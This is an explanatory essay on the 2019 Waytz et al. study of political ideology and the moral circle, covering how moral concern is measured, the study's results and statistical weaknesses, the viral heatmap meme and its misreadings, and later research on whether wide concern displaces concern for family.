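# Political ideology and the moral circle: the 2019 study by Adam Waytz and colleagues, and its bearing on AI

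## What a moral circle is and how psychologists measure one

In *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019) reported that political liberals, compared with conservatives, direct more of their moral concern towards wide, loosely bounded groups such as friends or the whole world, and less towards close, tightly bounded groups such as family or the nation. Liberals also gave a larger share of their concern to nonhumans, including animals, plants and the rest of nature. The paper appeared in *Nature Communications*. The five authors are Adam Waytz of Northwestern University, Ravi Iyer of Facebook, Liane Young of Boston College, Jonathan Haidt of New York University and Jesse Graham of the University of Utah. They use "liberal" in the American sense, for the political left, and "conservative" for the right.

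A moral circle is the set of people and other entities that a person thinks can be treated rightly or wrongly. Someone may think it is wrong to neglect a parent or cheat a stranger, be unsure whether it is wrong to mistreat a hen, and think that no way of handling a rock is right or wrong.

### Who should count, and who does

The image of concentric circles goes back at least to Hierocles, a second-century Stoic philosopher who held that duty is strongest towards the innermost circle. *Centripetal and centrifugal forces in the moral circle* (Graham, Waytz and colleagues, 2017) traces the modern version to the historian W. E. H. Lecky, who wrote in 1869 that benevolence at first includes only the family, then a class, a nation, a coalition of nations, all humanity and finally animals. Edmund Burke had expressed a similar idea in 1790, when he called love of "the little platoon we belong to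 in society" the first link in a series leading to love of country and mankind.

Psychologists mostly take the term "moral circle" from the philosopher Peter Singer's 1981 book *The Expanding Circle*. Singer argues that altruism began as a genetically based drive to protect kin and community, and that reasoning has since widened it into a consciously chosen ethic. He also argues that a boundary around one's own species is as arbitrary as one around one's own race, and that the only defensible boundary includes every being able to feel pleasure or pain, which means most animals.

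That is a claim about who should count, whereas psychologists who measure moral circles study whom people do count, and the answers can be quite different. Kirkland et al. (2022) define the circle in terms of people's beliefs, as a boundary around the entities "we believe do and do not deserve" concern. If a survey found that nine in ten people leave fish outside, that would neither strengthen nor weaken Singer's argument. His ethics also doesn't settle how concern develops in a person. Marshall et al. (2025) suggest that growing up may sometimes narrow the circle.

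*Moral concern* is how much a person cares about right and wrong done to an entity, as reported in a survey or task. *Moral consideration* means counting an entity's interests for its own sake when deciding what to do. Singer's argument is about who deserves moral consideration, which surveys of moral concern don't measure.

### Universalism and parochialism

Waytz and his co-authors compare two leanings, which they call *universalism* and *parochialism*. Universalism is concern for more distant and loosely structured groups relative to closer and tighter ones, and parochialism is the reverse. The authors note that "parochial" can sound like an insult and say they intend no such judgement.

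Universalism and parochialism both describe how a person's concern is balanced between closer and more distant people. If two people love their families equally, the one who cares more about foreigners counts as more universalist, even though she cares no less about her family. Both definitions also group distance with looseness, but a looser circle isn't always a more distant one. For instance, Waytz and colleagues treat friends as a wider and looser circle than family, but they concede that liberals might think of their friends as the inner circle.

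Waytz and colleagues give two reasons to expect people's moral circles to differ with their political ideology. One comes from research on how people handle uncertainty. Earlier studies had found that conservatives express a greater need for order, structure and closure (the wish for a settled answer over an open question), and that social liberals score higher on openness in personality tests while social conservatives score higher on conscientiousness. They reason that these preferences should also shape moral concern. People who like clear boundaries and stability should favour small, well-defined groups that are hard to enter or leave, while people at ease with ambiguity should favour large, porous ones.

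This argument by analogy fits some circles better than others. A family has clearer boundaries than a set of friends, but "all humans" is hardly a vaguer category than "my country", so the prediction about nation and world must depend more on size and distance than on structure.

The other reason is moral foundations theory, which Haidt and Graham helped to develop. According to this theory, people draw on several kinds of intuition when they make moral judgements, and they weight them differently. Liberals rely mainly on care (concern about suffering) and fairness. Conservatives give more weight than liberals do to loyalty, authority and sanctity (concern about purity). Care and fairness apply to any individual, whereas loyalty and authority presuppose a particular group, and sanctity often serves to protect such a group from contamination. People who lean on care and fairness should therefore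 have a wider moral circle than people who lean on the other three.

Graham and colleagues describe these as outward and inward pulls and stress that everyone feels both. Ten-month-old infants prefer to take a toy from someone who speaks their own language. By about fifteen months, they also pay more attention to an unequal division of goods than to an equal one, which suggests that they expect fairness. If everyone does feel both pulls, liberals and conservatives differ in how they balance them.

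### Three ways to measure a circle

Singer's boundary is all or nothing, and early psychological measures followed it: participants circled the entities they included or crossed out those they excluded. Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016), in *Moral expansiveness*, objected that concern comes in degrees. Their Moral Expansiveness Scale lists 30 entities, three from each of ten categories, among them family and friends, foreigners and other outsiders, "villains" such as murderers, clever and less clever animals, plants, and places such as a coral reef. Participants put each entity in one of four zones:

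- the inner circle (3 points), for entities whose welfare "you have a moral obligation to ensure";
- the outer circle (2 points), for entities that deserve moderate concern and carry a much weaker sense of obligation;
- the fringes (1 point), for entities that deserve minimal concern and create no obligation;
- outside the boundary (0 points), where concern would be "extreme or nonsensical".

The sum can range from 0 to 90. In the first sample, of 117 Americans, the average was 44.21 and individual totals ranged from 17 to 84. The total combines how many entities a person includes with how close to the center the person places them. Someone who puts 15 entities in the inner circle and 15 outside the boundary scores 45, and so does someone who puts 15 in the outer circle and 15 on the fringes.

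Because participants judge each entity separately, their answers don't have to form neat rings. On average, the 117 Americans ranked family and friends highest, then other humans, followed by animals and the natural world. Villains came last, below plants. Since a murderer is closer to us than a plant is by any measure of distance, people must consider more than distance.

The other two formats come from the 2019 paper and use a diagram of 16 concentric rings. The first nine are human: immediate family, extended family, closest friends, all friends, acquaintances, everyone you have ever met, all people in your country, all people on your continent, and all people on all continents. Ring 10 is all mammals, and ring 11 is all amphibians, reptiles, mammals, fish and birds. Rings 12 to 16 are all animals on earth, all animals in the universe including aliens, all living things including plants,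 all natural things including rocks, and all things in existence.

In the *moral allocation task*, participants divide 100 "moral units" among these 16 categories. The categories do not overlap, so units given to extended family do not count toward immediate family. In the ring task, participants click on the ring that marks the extent of their moral circle, and their choice includes every ring inside it, according to the instructions reprinted in the blog post *moral circles* (2024). Clicks like these produced the heatmap that later became a meme.

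Ana, an invented respondent, takes all three tests. She rates her family 3, strangers 2, animals 1 and trees 0. She gives 70 of her 100 units to immediate family, 20 to people on all continents and 10 to vertebrate animals. She marks ring 11 as the edge of her circle.

| | Rating (0–3) | Units (of 100) | Within ring 11? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate family | 3 | 70 | Yes |
| Acquaintances | not asked | 0 | Yes |
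| Strangers on all continents | 2 | 20 | Yes |
| Vertebrate animals | 1 | 10 | Yes |
| Trees | 0 | 0 | No |

Ana's answers are consistent because each one measures something different. Her ratings show how much each group matters to her on its own, her units show which groups she puts first when they must compete, and her ring shows how far her concern extends. A reader who saw only the 70 units might think her circle is narrow, while ring 11 alone might suggest that it is wide.

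Because the budget is fixed, a zero in the units column may mean only that Ana gave priority to something else. She gives nothing to acquaintances and nothing to trees, yet acquaintances are well inside her circle and trees are outside it. *moral circles* raises the same question about the real participants, asking whether they have no concern for what lies beyond their chosen ring or just less. If the rule against overlap is applied strictly, Ana's 10 units for vertebrates would go only to fish, birds, reptiles and amphibians and exclude mammals, which is almost certainly not what she means.

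Now suppose that Ana visits a farm and comes to care more about animals, and no less about anyone else. Her rating for animals can rise from 1 to 2 while her rating for family stays at 3. She may still click in the same place, since animals were already inside her circle. But in the allocation task, each unit she adds for animals has to come from her family or from strangers, so her allocation will show less concern for them even though she cares as much as before. The task also can't measure her total concern, because everyone hands out exactly 100 units, however much they care. Waytz and colleagues recognized this problem and ran one study without the limit.

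The researchers reduced each allocation to a few scores. One is the share that goes to humans, which for Ana is 90 per cent. For another, they multiplied the units in each category by its ring number and added the results. Ana's score is (70 × 1) + (20 × 9) + (10 × 11) = 360, on a scale from 100 (everything to immediate family) to 1,600 (everything to ring 16). This second score counts the step from family to extended family as equal to the step from mammals to all vertebrates, which is only a convention.

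### How to read a correlation

Most findings in this field are correlations. A correlation, written *r*, is a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures move together. At 1, both rise together along a straight line; at −1, one falls along a straight line as the other rises; and at 0, they have no straight-line relation. The square of *r* is the share of variance (the spread of people's scores around the average) that the two measures have in common.

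If the correlation between conservatism and the share of units that people give to humans is *r* = 0.3, the two measures share 9 per cent of their variance (0.3 squared is 0.09). If both measures also follow a bell curve, the more conservative of two people picked at random will give the larger share to humans about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the measures were unrelated. The tendency is real, but it is a poor guide to any one person, and the correlation does not show which of the two causes the other.

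The size of a correlation is also separate from its statistical significance. A correlation is significant if chance alone would seldom produce one so far from zero, and with thousands of participants, even very small correlations pass that test. One of the 2019 results, from more than 3,000 people, is *r* = 0.065. That is about 0.4 per cent shared variance, and Waytz and colleagues call the correlation "exceedingly small".

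The link between moral foundations and the width of the moral circle looks respectable by this standard, but it varies across foundations and samples. Among 119 people, Crimston and colleagues found that scores on the Moral Expansiveness Scale correlated at 0.26 with care, −0.31 with loyalty, −0.27 with authority and −0.24 with purity. The correlation with fairness was 0.09, which was not distinguishable from zero. In their next sample, of 289 people, the correlation with fairness rose to 0.19 and the correlation with loyalty weakened to −0.10. None of these correlations explains more than a tenth of the variance.

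The direct link with politics is less reliable, and it seems to depend on which entities are on the list. In the first sample of 117, neither economic nor social conservatism correlated significantly with the scale. For *Moral expansiveness short form* (2018), Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues gave roughly half of 518 Americans the full scale and the rest a version with ten entities. Total scores on the full scale correlated at −0.25 with economic conservatism and −0.18 with social conservatism. On the short version, the correlations were −0.08 and −0.11, and neither was significant. The researchers think this is probably because the short list leaves out politically charged entries such as refugees, terrorists and the country's leader. Some of the difference could be due to chance, since groups of this size are too small to distinguish −0.18 from −0.11.

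## What the seven studies asked and found

Waytz and colleagues had thousands of participants for their first five studies, while Crimston's samples numbered in the hundreds. These participants were volunteers on YourMorals.org, a website where visitors fill in psychological questionnaires and compare their scores with other people's. For the last two studies, Waytz and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants placed their politics on a seven-point scale from "very liberal" to "very conservative". A positive correlation in the table means that more conservative participants scored higher.

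| Study | People | Liberal / conservative | Measure | Correlation with conservatism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 3,364 | 78% / 12% | Love of family | 0.065 |
| | | | Love of friends | −0.065 |
| | | | Love of all others | −0.20 |
| 1b | 13,156 | 73% / 14% | Valuing national security | 0.46 |
| | | | Valuing universalism | −0.41 |
| 1c | 14,178 | 75% / 14% | Identification with community | 0.07 |
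| | | | Identification with country | 0.28 |
| | | | Identification with all humanity | −0.34 |
| 2a | 4,428 | 71% / 16% | Liking for tight dot patterns | 0.20 |
| 2b | 2,074 | 71% / 16% | Liking for tight dot patterns | 0.15 |
| 3a | 131 | 49% / 27% | Share of 100 moral units given to humans | 0.32 |
| 3b | 263 | 67% / 16% | Share of unlimited moral units given to humans | 0.14 |

### Family, friends, nation and world

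In Study 1a, participants rated their agreement with statements about four kinds of love, such as "My friends and I look out for each other". Ideology was only very weakly linked to love of family and friends. If both measures followed a bell curve, the more conservative of two people picked at random would report more love of family about 52 times in 100. Gender predicted both kinds of love more strongly than ideology did. After adjusting for age, education and gender, the researchers found that the coefficients for love of family were 0.10 for conservatism and −0.14 for being male. For love of friends, they were −0.05 and −0.17. Romantic love had no detectable link with ideology.

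The only non-negligible result in Study 1a was for love of people in general, at −0.20. Iyer, Koleva and colleagues (2012) reported a similar finding in *Understanding Libertarian Morality*. Among American visitors to the same website who answered a questionnaire about the same four kinds of love, liberals and conservatives differed little except in their feelings towards people in general.

The correlations in Study 1b are far larger but harder to interpret. Participants rated how important 58 values were as guiding principles in their lives. Waytz and his co-authors measured universalism with a set of items about peace and equality, and nationalism with a single item, "national security (protection of my nation from enemies)". The left and right already argue about these things. Someone may rate national security highly out of fear of attack and still care about foreigners as much as anyone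 else, so the 0.46 correlation for nationalism probably includes a good deal of ordinary disagreement over defence policy.

Study 1c measures concern more directly. Its questionnaire has nine questions each about people in one's community, people in one's country and all humans everywhere, including how far participants "feel a part of, feel love toward, have concern for" each group. Conservatives identified more with their country and liberals more with humanity. The researchers had made no prediction about community, and the correlation between ideology and identification with community was only 0.07.

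Distance alone does not easily explain that order, because conservatism is linked much more strongly to country than to community or family, which are both closer. An analysis by Iyer and colleagues may help explain it. They used the answers of 630 people who had completed the identification questionnaire, the love questionnaire and a third one about individualism, and found that the measures fell into two groups, one for broad social ties and one for tight ones. Identification with community belonged to both groups almost equally, with loadings (how strongly a measure belongs to a group) of 0.58 and 0.51. If feeling part of a community is partly a broad attachment and partly a tight one, the two parts would have opposite links to ideology that largely cancel out.

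### Moving dots

Waytz and colleagues concede that the results of Studies 1a to 1c are "perhaps unsurprising", given the known disagreements between liberals and conservatives. To test whether the difference extended beyond policy, they then used shapes with no political content.

Participants in Study 2a saw 30 pairs of animations, each with six dots. They watched each pair for three seconds and then had five seconds to choose the one they liked better or click "I have no preference at all". In one pattern, which was the tight one, the dots stayed fixed as a triangle. In the other two, the dots either moved individually while the group kept its triangular shape or orbited freely. The researchers subtracted the percentage of choices for the tight pattern from the percentage for the other two. The more conservative participants were, the more they tended to prefer the tight pattern, with a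 correlation of 0.20.

In some animations all six dots were also the same colour, and in others each was a different colour. The researchers predicted that liberals would prefer the mixed colours, but found no significant relationship (*r* = −0.01). They conclude that ideology is related to preferences for how the patterns move, not for variety in general. That may be right, but they drew this distinction only after one of their two predictions had failed.

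Study 2b was a shorter version, with 12 pairs and ten dots of a single colour, which formed either a triangle or a circle. The correlation between ideology and liking for tight patterns was 0.15. The researchers also expected conservatives to prefer triangles and liberals to prefer circles, on the theory that no dot in a circle looks more important than the rest. The correlation between ideology and shape preference was 0.04, just short of significance, and became significant only after they adjusted for age, education and gender.

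The researchers originally designed both studies to explore how people feel about "superorganisms", groups that seem to act as a single being. They write that they saw the relevance to moral circles "upon reexamining" the work. They had expected from the start that liberals would like disordered groups more, but the idea that a cluster of dots can stand in for a social circle came later. To support that idea, they cite research showing that people often see moving shapes as if they were alive. The procedure they describe includes no check on whether these participants saw the shapes that way, and liking a motionless triangle is different from caring about anyone.

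The researchers therefore looked for a link between people's responses to the dots and their social attachments. In Study 2a, 921 participants had also completed Study 1a, 1b or 1c, as had 679 in Study 2b. For each of them, the researchers averaged the "loose" measures (love of friends, love of all others, universalism and identification with humanity) and subtracted the average of the "tight" ones (love of family, national security and identification with country). A person needed at least one measure of each kind to receive a score.

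They then ran a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of the relationship between two variables runs through a third. It first estimates how much liking for loose dots changes with each step towards conservatism, then how much the social score changes with liking for loose dots among people of the same ideology. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect. To judge whether chance could have produced it, they drew 20,000 random resamples from the data and recalculated the product each time. Researchers usually report mediation if the range that covers 95 per cent of the results excludes zero.

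In Study 2a the range was −0.02 to −0.0002, which barely excludes zero. For Study 2b, the text in the US National Library of Medicine's archive gives −0.04 to −0.095. These limits are in the wrong order, because −0.095 is the lower number. Either the limits are swapped or the second is missing a zero and should be −0.0095. Both corrected ranges exclude zero, but they imply effects of rather different sizes.

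Neither range shows that a taste for loose patterns causes anyone to care about distant people. The researchers measured ideology and taste in dots but assigned neither, and three variables that all correlate with one another will often show "mediation" whichever one goes in the middle. A common cause would produce the same result. For example, a strong wish for order might lead some people to like fixed triangles, vote conservative and value national security. Unless the analysis included a good measure of that wish, it could report an indirect effect through taste in dots even if that taste had no influence on anything.

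Waytz and his co-authors accept that they can't fully establish cause. They believe that a desire for closure or openness both shapes people's preferences about dots and leads them towards tighter or looser social circles. If this common-cause explanation is correct, a liking for tight patterns is a result of that desire and not a means by which ideology affects moral concern.

### Dividing moral units

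Studies 3a and 3b come closest to measuring moral concern as defined earlier. The researchers asked participants to think about their capacity "to help, to give, to be charitable, to show empathy", and to treat moral units as a currency to spend on others. That wording mixes concern with generosity, and people can usually sympathize with more others than they have the money or time to help.

In Study 3a, participants divided 100 units among the 16 categories twice, once as they do in daily life and once as a person ideally should. More conservative participants gave a larger share to humans both times, with correlations of 0.32 for daily life and 0.26 for the ideal. Waytz and colleagues infer that liberals and conservatives each think their own way of distributing concern is right. The difference was no larger for the ideal division than for the everyday one, although a larger difference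 would be expected if liberals had only been more ashamed of favouring their own.

The *weighted circle score*, the ring-number total on which Ana scored 360, correlated at −0.33 with conservatism. Ben, another invented respondent, gives 40 units to his closest friends (ring 3) and 60 to all his friends (ring 4). He also scores 360 (40 × 3 + 60 × 4), though he gives nothing to strangers or animals. Someone who spreads the units evenly over all 16 rings to avoid thinking about the task scores 850.

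The weighted score's correlation of −0.33 adds less evidence than an independent result would, because it largely repeats the 0.32 correlation. The seven nonhuman categories occupy the seven outermost rings, so people who give more to nonhumans will usually have higher scores. With only 131 participants, neither figure is precise. The 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.32, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.16 to 0.47.

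For Study 3b the researchers removed the limit, so the 263 participants could give any amount to any category. The correlation between conservatism and the human share was 0.14, which accounts for about 2 per cent of the variance. The tendency therefore didn't depend entirely on the fixed budget, though it may be quite weak without one. The samples are too small to show that the budget produced half of the original effect, because a gap as wide as the one between 0.32 and 0.14 could arise by chance roughly one time in thirteen.

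### One answer of 10^53

In Study 3b, ideology had no significant correlation with total units (*r* = 0.04), or with the units given to humans or to nonhumans. Waytz and his co-authors conclude that liberals and conservatives have the same amount of moral regard overall but distribute it differently. The totals can't support that conclusion because they ranged from 10 to 10^53.

An ordinary correlation depends on how far each person is from the average. Suppose that 262 people give totals between ten and a million, and one person gives 10^53. The average is then about 4 × 10^50, and someone who gave ten is as far below it as someone who gave a million, to dozens of decimal places. The correlation therefore depends almost entirely on the politics of the person with the huge total. It equals the number of standard deviations between that person's ideology and the average ideology, divided by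 about 16.

A participant about two-thirds of a standard deviation to the right of the average would therefore produce a correlation of 0.04 alone. In a sample with four times as many liberals as conservatives, that participant could well be a moderate. The correlation was 0.04 in all three cases, which also suggests a single outlier, because one participant who typed enormous numbers for both humans and nonhumans would produce this pattern whatever the other 262 people did.

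The researchers had decided in advance not to exclude outliers. They report that all the results stay the same without the one participant whose total was more than three standard deviations from the mean. This is only partly reassuring, because such a large total also inflates the standard deviation, here to about 6 × 10^51. A total of 10^51 would have fallen within the cutoff, and it would dominate the correlation in the same way once the largest total was removed.

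Correlating the ranks of the totals instead of the totals themselves would have limited the effect of outliers. *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed* illustrates this with 100 simulated observations of two unrelated variables and a single outlier. As the outlier moves further away, the ordinary correlation rises but the rank correlation doesn't change. However, comparing totals means little unless people mean the same thing by a unit, and ranks wouldn't show that they do. The human share avoids both problems because it compares each person's units only with that person's other units and always lies between 0 and 1.

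### Other samples, other countries and other politics

Waytz and his co-authors raise several further objections to their own work and have data to answer some of them. The most obvious is that liberals outnumbered conservatives in every sample, by more than six to one in Study 1a. Iyer and colleagues also describe visitors to YourMorals.org as more educated, more politically aware and more often white than Americans in general. They warn that people may have their political and moral differences more in mind on such a website, which could make correlations with ideology look larger than they are elsewhere.

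In reply, Waytz and colleagues analysed nationally representative American data from the World Values Survey, an international survey repeated every few years. Conservatives again showed relatively more concern for family over friends, nation over world and humans over nonhumans. The data run from 1994 to 2014, so the pattern isn't limited to the polarized years just before the paper came out. The article gives only the direction of these differences, not their size, which matters because the original correlations range from trivial to fairly large.

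The terms "liberal" and "conservative" can be misleading outside the United States. Australia's Liberal Party, for example, is centre-right. The website told visitors that "liberal" included the left and "conservative" the right. Participants from other countries showed the same pattern as Americans in Studies 1a to 2b. A separate check also found the pattern in Canada, Australia and Western Europe, but results were more mixed in Eastern Europe, where many countries have a communist past.

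A much larger survey suggests that the exceptions extend well beyond Eastern Europe. In *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) report on a survey of about 64,000 people, with nationally representative samples from 60 countries. Respondents imagined dividing $1,000, or the local equivalent, between a stranger and someone closer to them, such as a relative, a neighbour or a person of the same religion. A more even split counted as more universalist.

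Across the whole sample, universalists gave more support to reducing inequality, helping the global poor and admitting immigrants. These links were about twice as strong in rich Western countries as in other rich countries such as Japan and South Korea. In poorer countries, universalism explained very little of people's political views. The researchers checked whether less reliable answers in poorer countries could explain the difference and found no sign that they did.

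Cappelen and colleagues measured opinions on policy, while participants in the 2019 study labelled themselves liberal or conservative, so the results aren't directly comparable. Waytz and his co-authors could also reply that they link universalism to an open style of thinking, which isn't necessarily left-wing everywhere. But applying the American pattern to India or Nigeria would still require evidence from those countries.

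The same survey bears on whether friends are a wider circle than family. In 42 of the 60 countries, friends received the second-strongest favouritism, usually behind family, which suggests they are an inner circle. But when Iyer and colleagues sorted their measures into broad and tight ties, love of friends fell mainly on the broad side (a loading of 0.53, against 0.35 on the tight side). Friends seem to belong partly to both groups. This matters little here, because ideology only weakly predicted love of friends.

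Waytz and colleagues offer arguments, but no data, on whether ideology shapes how far people's moral concern extends or the reverse. They treat ideology as the starting point because political psychologists usually do, but they accept that coming to care about distant people may instead move someone to the left. They think differences in temperament probably precede both.

Waytz and colleagues also left out libertarians, whom they describe as low in both universalism and the group-centred values typical of conservatives. Iyer and colleagues had already found that libertarians reported less love for family, romantic partners and people in general than liberals or conservatives did, and about as little love for friends as conservatives. Libertarians also identified less with their community than either group, and no more with the world than conservatives did. A scale that runs from parochial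 to universalist has no obvious place for people who are low on both. Libertarians were a sizeable group on YourMorals.org, where 11,994 American visitors called themselves libertarian between 2007 and 2011, compared with 21,278 who chose one of the three conservative labels.

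## The viral heatmap and whether wide concern displaces close concern

The most widely seen part of the 2019 paper is a pair of side-by-side heatmaps of the 16 rings, discussed in one paragraph of its results. According to *Moral Circles Heatmap*, an entry in the online meme encyclopedia Know Your Meme, the hottest spot falls around "all of your friends" for conservatives and around all living things, including plants and trees, for liberals. The heatmaps do not show that liberals care more about trees than about their own families, though many people on social media have taken them as proof of this.

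### What the colours stand for

The heatmaps come from the ring task in Study 3a, not from the task of allocating 100 moral units. Participants read that each ring includes the rings inside it, then clicked on the edge of their own moral circle. The survey software coloured the areas where clicks clustered. Waytz and colleagues made one map for the 64 liberals and another for the 36 conservatives, and left out the 31 moderates.

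A hot spot therefore marks an outer edge that many people chose. Ana would add colour at ring 11 and none at the centre, even though she gave her family 70 of her 100 units. If the software had instead coloured every ring that each participant included, both maps would be hottest in the middle, because every possible click includes immediate family. They would differ only in how quickly the colour faded towards the rim.

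Waytz and his co-authors made the misreading easy by captioning the heatmaps with terms from the other task, in which participants divided 100 moral units. They write that the maps indicate "highest moral allocation", and they give the top of the colour scale as 20 units for liberals and 12 for conservatives. A reader could conclude that liberals had given 20 of their 100 units to a spot near the edge.

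It is unclear what these other units are, because Qualtrics, whose software drew the maps, doesn't describe how it turns clicks into colours. If they are something like a count of neighbouring clicks, the deepest red stands for more people on the liberal map than on the conservative one, but almost the same share of each group (20 out of 64 liberals, or 31 per cent, and 12 out of 36 conservatives, or 33 per cent). In that case, the unequal scales are confusing but don't distort the comparison much.

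The difference between the maps is probably real, though it is based on the clicks of 100 people. Only 11 of them called themselves very liberal and only 10 very conservative, too few to tell much about either group. Waytz and colleagues describe the heatmaps as qualitative and report no statistical test of them. Anyone who replots the published click positions has to guess how they lined up with the original image, but the liberal clicks still tend to fall further out, many of them around the rings for animals, aliens and all living things.

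### How the meme spread

The idea that caring about distant others makes liberals care less about those nearby is older than the meme. When the paper was new, a blogger on Patheos presented it as evidence for the stereotype that liberals care for wider circles "at the expense of the smaller". By November 2021, a user of the humour site iFunny had reposted the heatmaps with the comment that liberals "are all mentally ill".

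In May 2023 the writer Rob Henderson posted the heatmaps on X, writing that liberals care most about "plants, trees, and inert entities such as rocks". The post drew more than 520,000 views. Henderson included a screenshot of the paper's methods, but it showed the passage about a different task, dividing 100 moral units, so readers who checked the heatmaps against it would have become more convinced of the wrong interpretation.

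The image didn't spread widely until 2024. That September the right-wing commentator Jack Posobiec posted it as evidence that liberals care more about what is far from them than about what is close. By December it needed no explanation, and a user who only marvelled at "how much it really does all come down to this" got 40,000 likes within two weeks. On New Year's Eve another user replaced the conservative map with a steak and the liberal one with half an avocado.

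In early 2025, according to Big Think's *The story behind the internet's most viral (and misunderstood) political meme*, people used the maps to defend the shutdown of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, arguing that liberals spend the country's limited compassion abroad. Braver Angels, an American group that tries to reduce political polarization, told members in a notice for an October 2025 discussion that the US Department of Homeland Security had tweeted the image to justify its immigration policies. Dolan (2026), in *Viral heatmap meme gets it wrong*, also lists the department among those who have used the heatmap to claim that liberals put strangers and animals before family and friends.

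The podcast host Liv Boeree, quoted by Big Think, correctly read the maps as showing where the edges of people's circles lie, not where their focus is. Know Your Meme reprints the instruction that each ring includes the ones inside it, but wrongly presents the heatmap as the result of dividing 100 units. Big Think amended its article on 4 March 2025 to clarify the difference between the two tasks.

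The points task gives some support to people who use the meme. With a fixed number of points to allocate, liberals gave relatively more to nonhumans, and Waytz and colleagues report that the more liberal people were, the closer they came to dividing the points equally between humans and nonhumans.

But the human share counts a participant's mother and strangers on other continents in the same total. Moving every unit from one to the other wouldn't change the score, so it can't show that liberals prefer strangers to relatives. It doesn't show a preference for rocks either. A participant who gave each of the 16 rings an equal 6.25 units would spend about 44 on the seven nonhuman rings without ranking any of them above a relative.

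### Rating family and strangers separately

Neither task in Study 3a could show whether wide concern displaces close concern. The ring task rules out displacement because nobody can include strangers and leave out family. Displacement is built into the points task, where every unit given to a stranger leaves one less for someone else. Study 3b removed the limit on units, but one of its totals is 10^53, so the totals are of little use.

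Law, Bae and colleagues (2026) tested the claim directly in *Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion*. "Inversion" here means that liberals have reversed the usual order of concern. Liane Young is an author of both this paper and the 2019 one. The two are compatible because the earlier paper compared how liberals and conservatives balance their concern, and a person can direct more of their concern outward than someone else does and still put family first.

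In the first study, the researchers gave a short version of the Moral Expansiveness Scale to a nationally representative sample of 1,000 American adults. On that scale, someone can put both a cousin and a foreigner in the inner circle, or neither. People who gave higher ratings to human outgroups also tended to give higher ratings to their relatives. If concern for outsiders used up concern for relatives, the correlation should have been negative.

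In the second study, the researchers reanalysed four earlier online samples, totalling 3,201 Americans, who had rated a longer list that included romantic partners, friends, members of the opposing political party and coral reefs. Liberals had larger moral circles overall. Dolan reports that the difference came from liberals' greater concern for marginalized people and the environment, not from lower concern for family and friends. Both liberals and conservatives rated those closest to them far above outgroups and nature.

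Liberals might have made a meme of one result from the representative sample. In *Dispelling the Myth of Moral Inversion*, an earlier version of the work, Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) reported that very conservative participants showed no difference in concern for ingroups and outgroups, because they were less concerned about people close to them. The pattern disappeared in the third study, which was preregistered. Law told Dolan to treat the earlier result as "a lead for future work rather than a firm result".

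That third study had 899 adult participants, with roughly equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives, unlike the 2019 samples. Participants first rated each category freely, then divided 100 points among the categories, which now included future generations. In the free ratings, every ideological group again rated close others highest. When dividing the points, liberals gave more than conservatives to plants and future generations and slightly less to family and friends, but every group still gave the most to close others.

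The same people therefore showed a trade-off in one format and not in the other, which is strong evidence that the format matters. In the argument about USAID, the free ratings count against the claim that liberals don't love their families, since that claim is about feeling. The complaint that money sent abroad is not available at home is about a budget, so the 100-point allocation is a closer comparison. It gives that conservative complaint some basis, though the difference in what close others receive is small.

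The free ratings are less decisive than they look, for two reasons. Some people choose high numbers for everything, which alone would produce a positive correlation between concern for relatives and concern for outsiders. The scale also stops at 3, so if most people give their relatives the maximum, the ratings can't show who cares more, and a modest difference between liberals and conservatives could go unnoticed. Neither problem would make people rank strangers above family, so the finding that close others come first is safer than the finding that liberals and conservatives care about them equally.

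Study 1a of the 2019 paper provides some independent support for near-equality, since ideology made almost no difference to love of family. All of this evidence is still self-reported, and participants gave up nothing even when they allocated the 100 points. Law and his co-authors want to repeat the test with tasks in which participants must give something up to be generous.

Law describes the priority people give to those closest to them as large and highly consistent, and the ideological differences in concern for distant targets as "often on the order of one to three percent of the variance". That corresponds to correlations of roughly 0.10 to 0.17. If both measures follow a bell curve, the more liberal of two randomly chosen people would express more concern for a distant target about 53% to 56% of the time. Study 3b's correlation of 0.14 falls within this range. The 0.32 from Study 3a,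 which had half as many participants, now looks like the high end of what to expect.

### Circles that are not concentric

The ring diagram is also based on the assumption that everyone's concern widens in the same order, from all of humanity out to nature, but many people don't follow that order. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness*, analysed surveys of 7,443 students in many countries and of 640,178 people from nationally representative samples. At least 25 per cent reported valuing nature over humans, and about 35 per cent reported valuing humans over nature.

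This doesn't necessarily make their answers to a ring task wrong. Someone who rates a forest 3 and foreigners 2 includes both, so a click on the ring for all living things marks the right boundary and omits only the order. The format doesn't work for someone who would include the forest but exclude the foreigners, because every ring that contains the forest also contains the foreigners. Some of the liberal clicks far from the centre could come from such people, and on the heatmap they would look the same as clicks from people who care about everyone.

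People who valued nature over humans tended to show somewhat more bias against outgroups and stronger support for protecting the environment. This preference was also more common in countries with higher human development and better environmental records, though national characteristics explained only 5 to 7 per cent of the variance in how much moral worth people assigned. The researchers found no consistent evidence that valuing nature comes at the expense of valuing humans. "Humans" here means people in general or outsiders, so someone who values a coral reef more than foreigners may still value a sister more than either.

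The top of the order seems much more stable than the rest. In the four studies of *People Who Identify with All of Humanity Make Less of a Moral Distinction Between Close and Distant People*, Chinese participants placed family and close friends at the core, fellow citizens further out, foreigners and stigmatized groups at the fringes, and murderers outside. Participants who identified strongly with all humanity showed a smaller gap between the core and the fringes. That could reflect more concern for foreigners or less concern for family, and we can't tell which from the size of the gap alone.

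Some people think the gap should be wide. Marshall et al. describe critics who oppose widening moral circles and call for an ordered sense of care, or *ordo amoris*. If all they ask is that family come first, liberals on average already agree. Any remaining disagreement is over how steeply concern should fall with distance, and surveys of what people feel can't settle that.

### How steeply generosity falls

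Economists have measured this steepness by asking people to divide hypothetical money. In *Moral Universalism and the Structure of Ideology*, Enke, Rodríguez-Padilla and Zimmermann (2022) surveyed about 11,000 people in the United States, Australia, France, Germany and Sweden. Respondents repeatedly divided $100 between two equally rich people. In one task, the two were a member of the respondent's extended family and a randomly chosen person from the same country. Other tasks involved foreigners.

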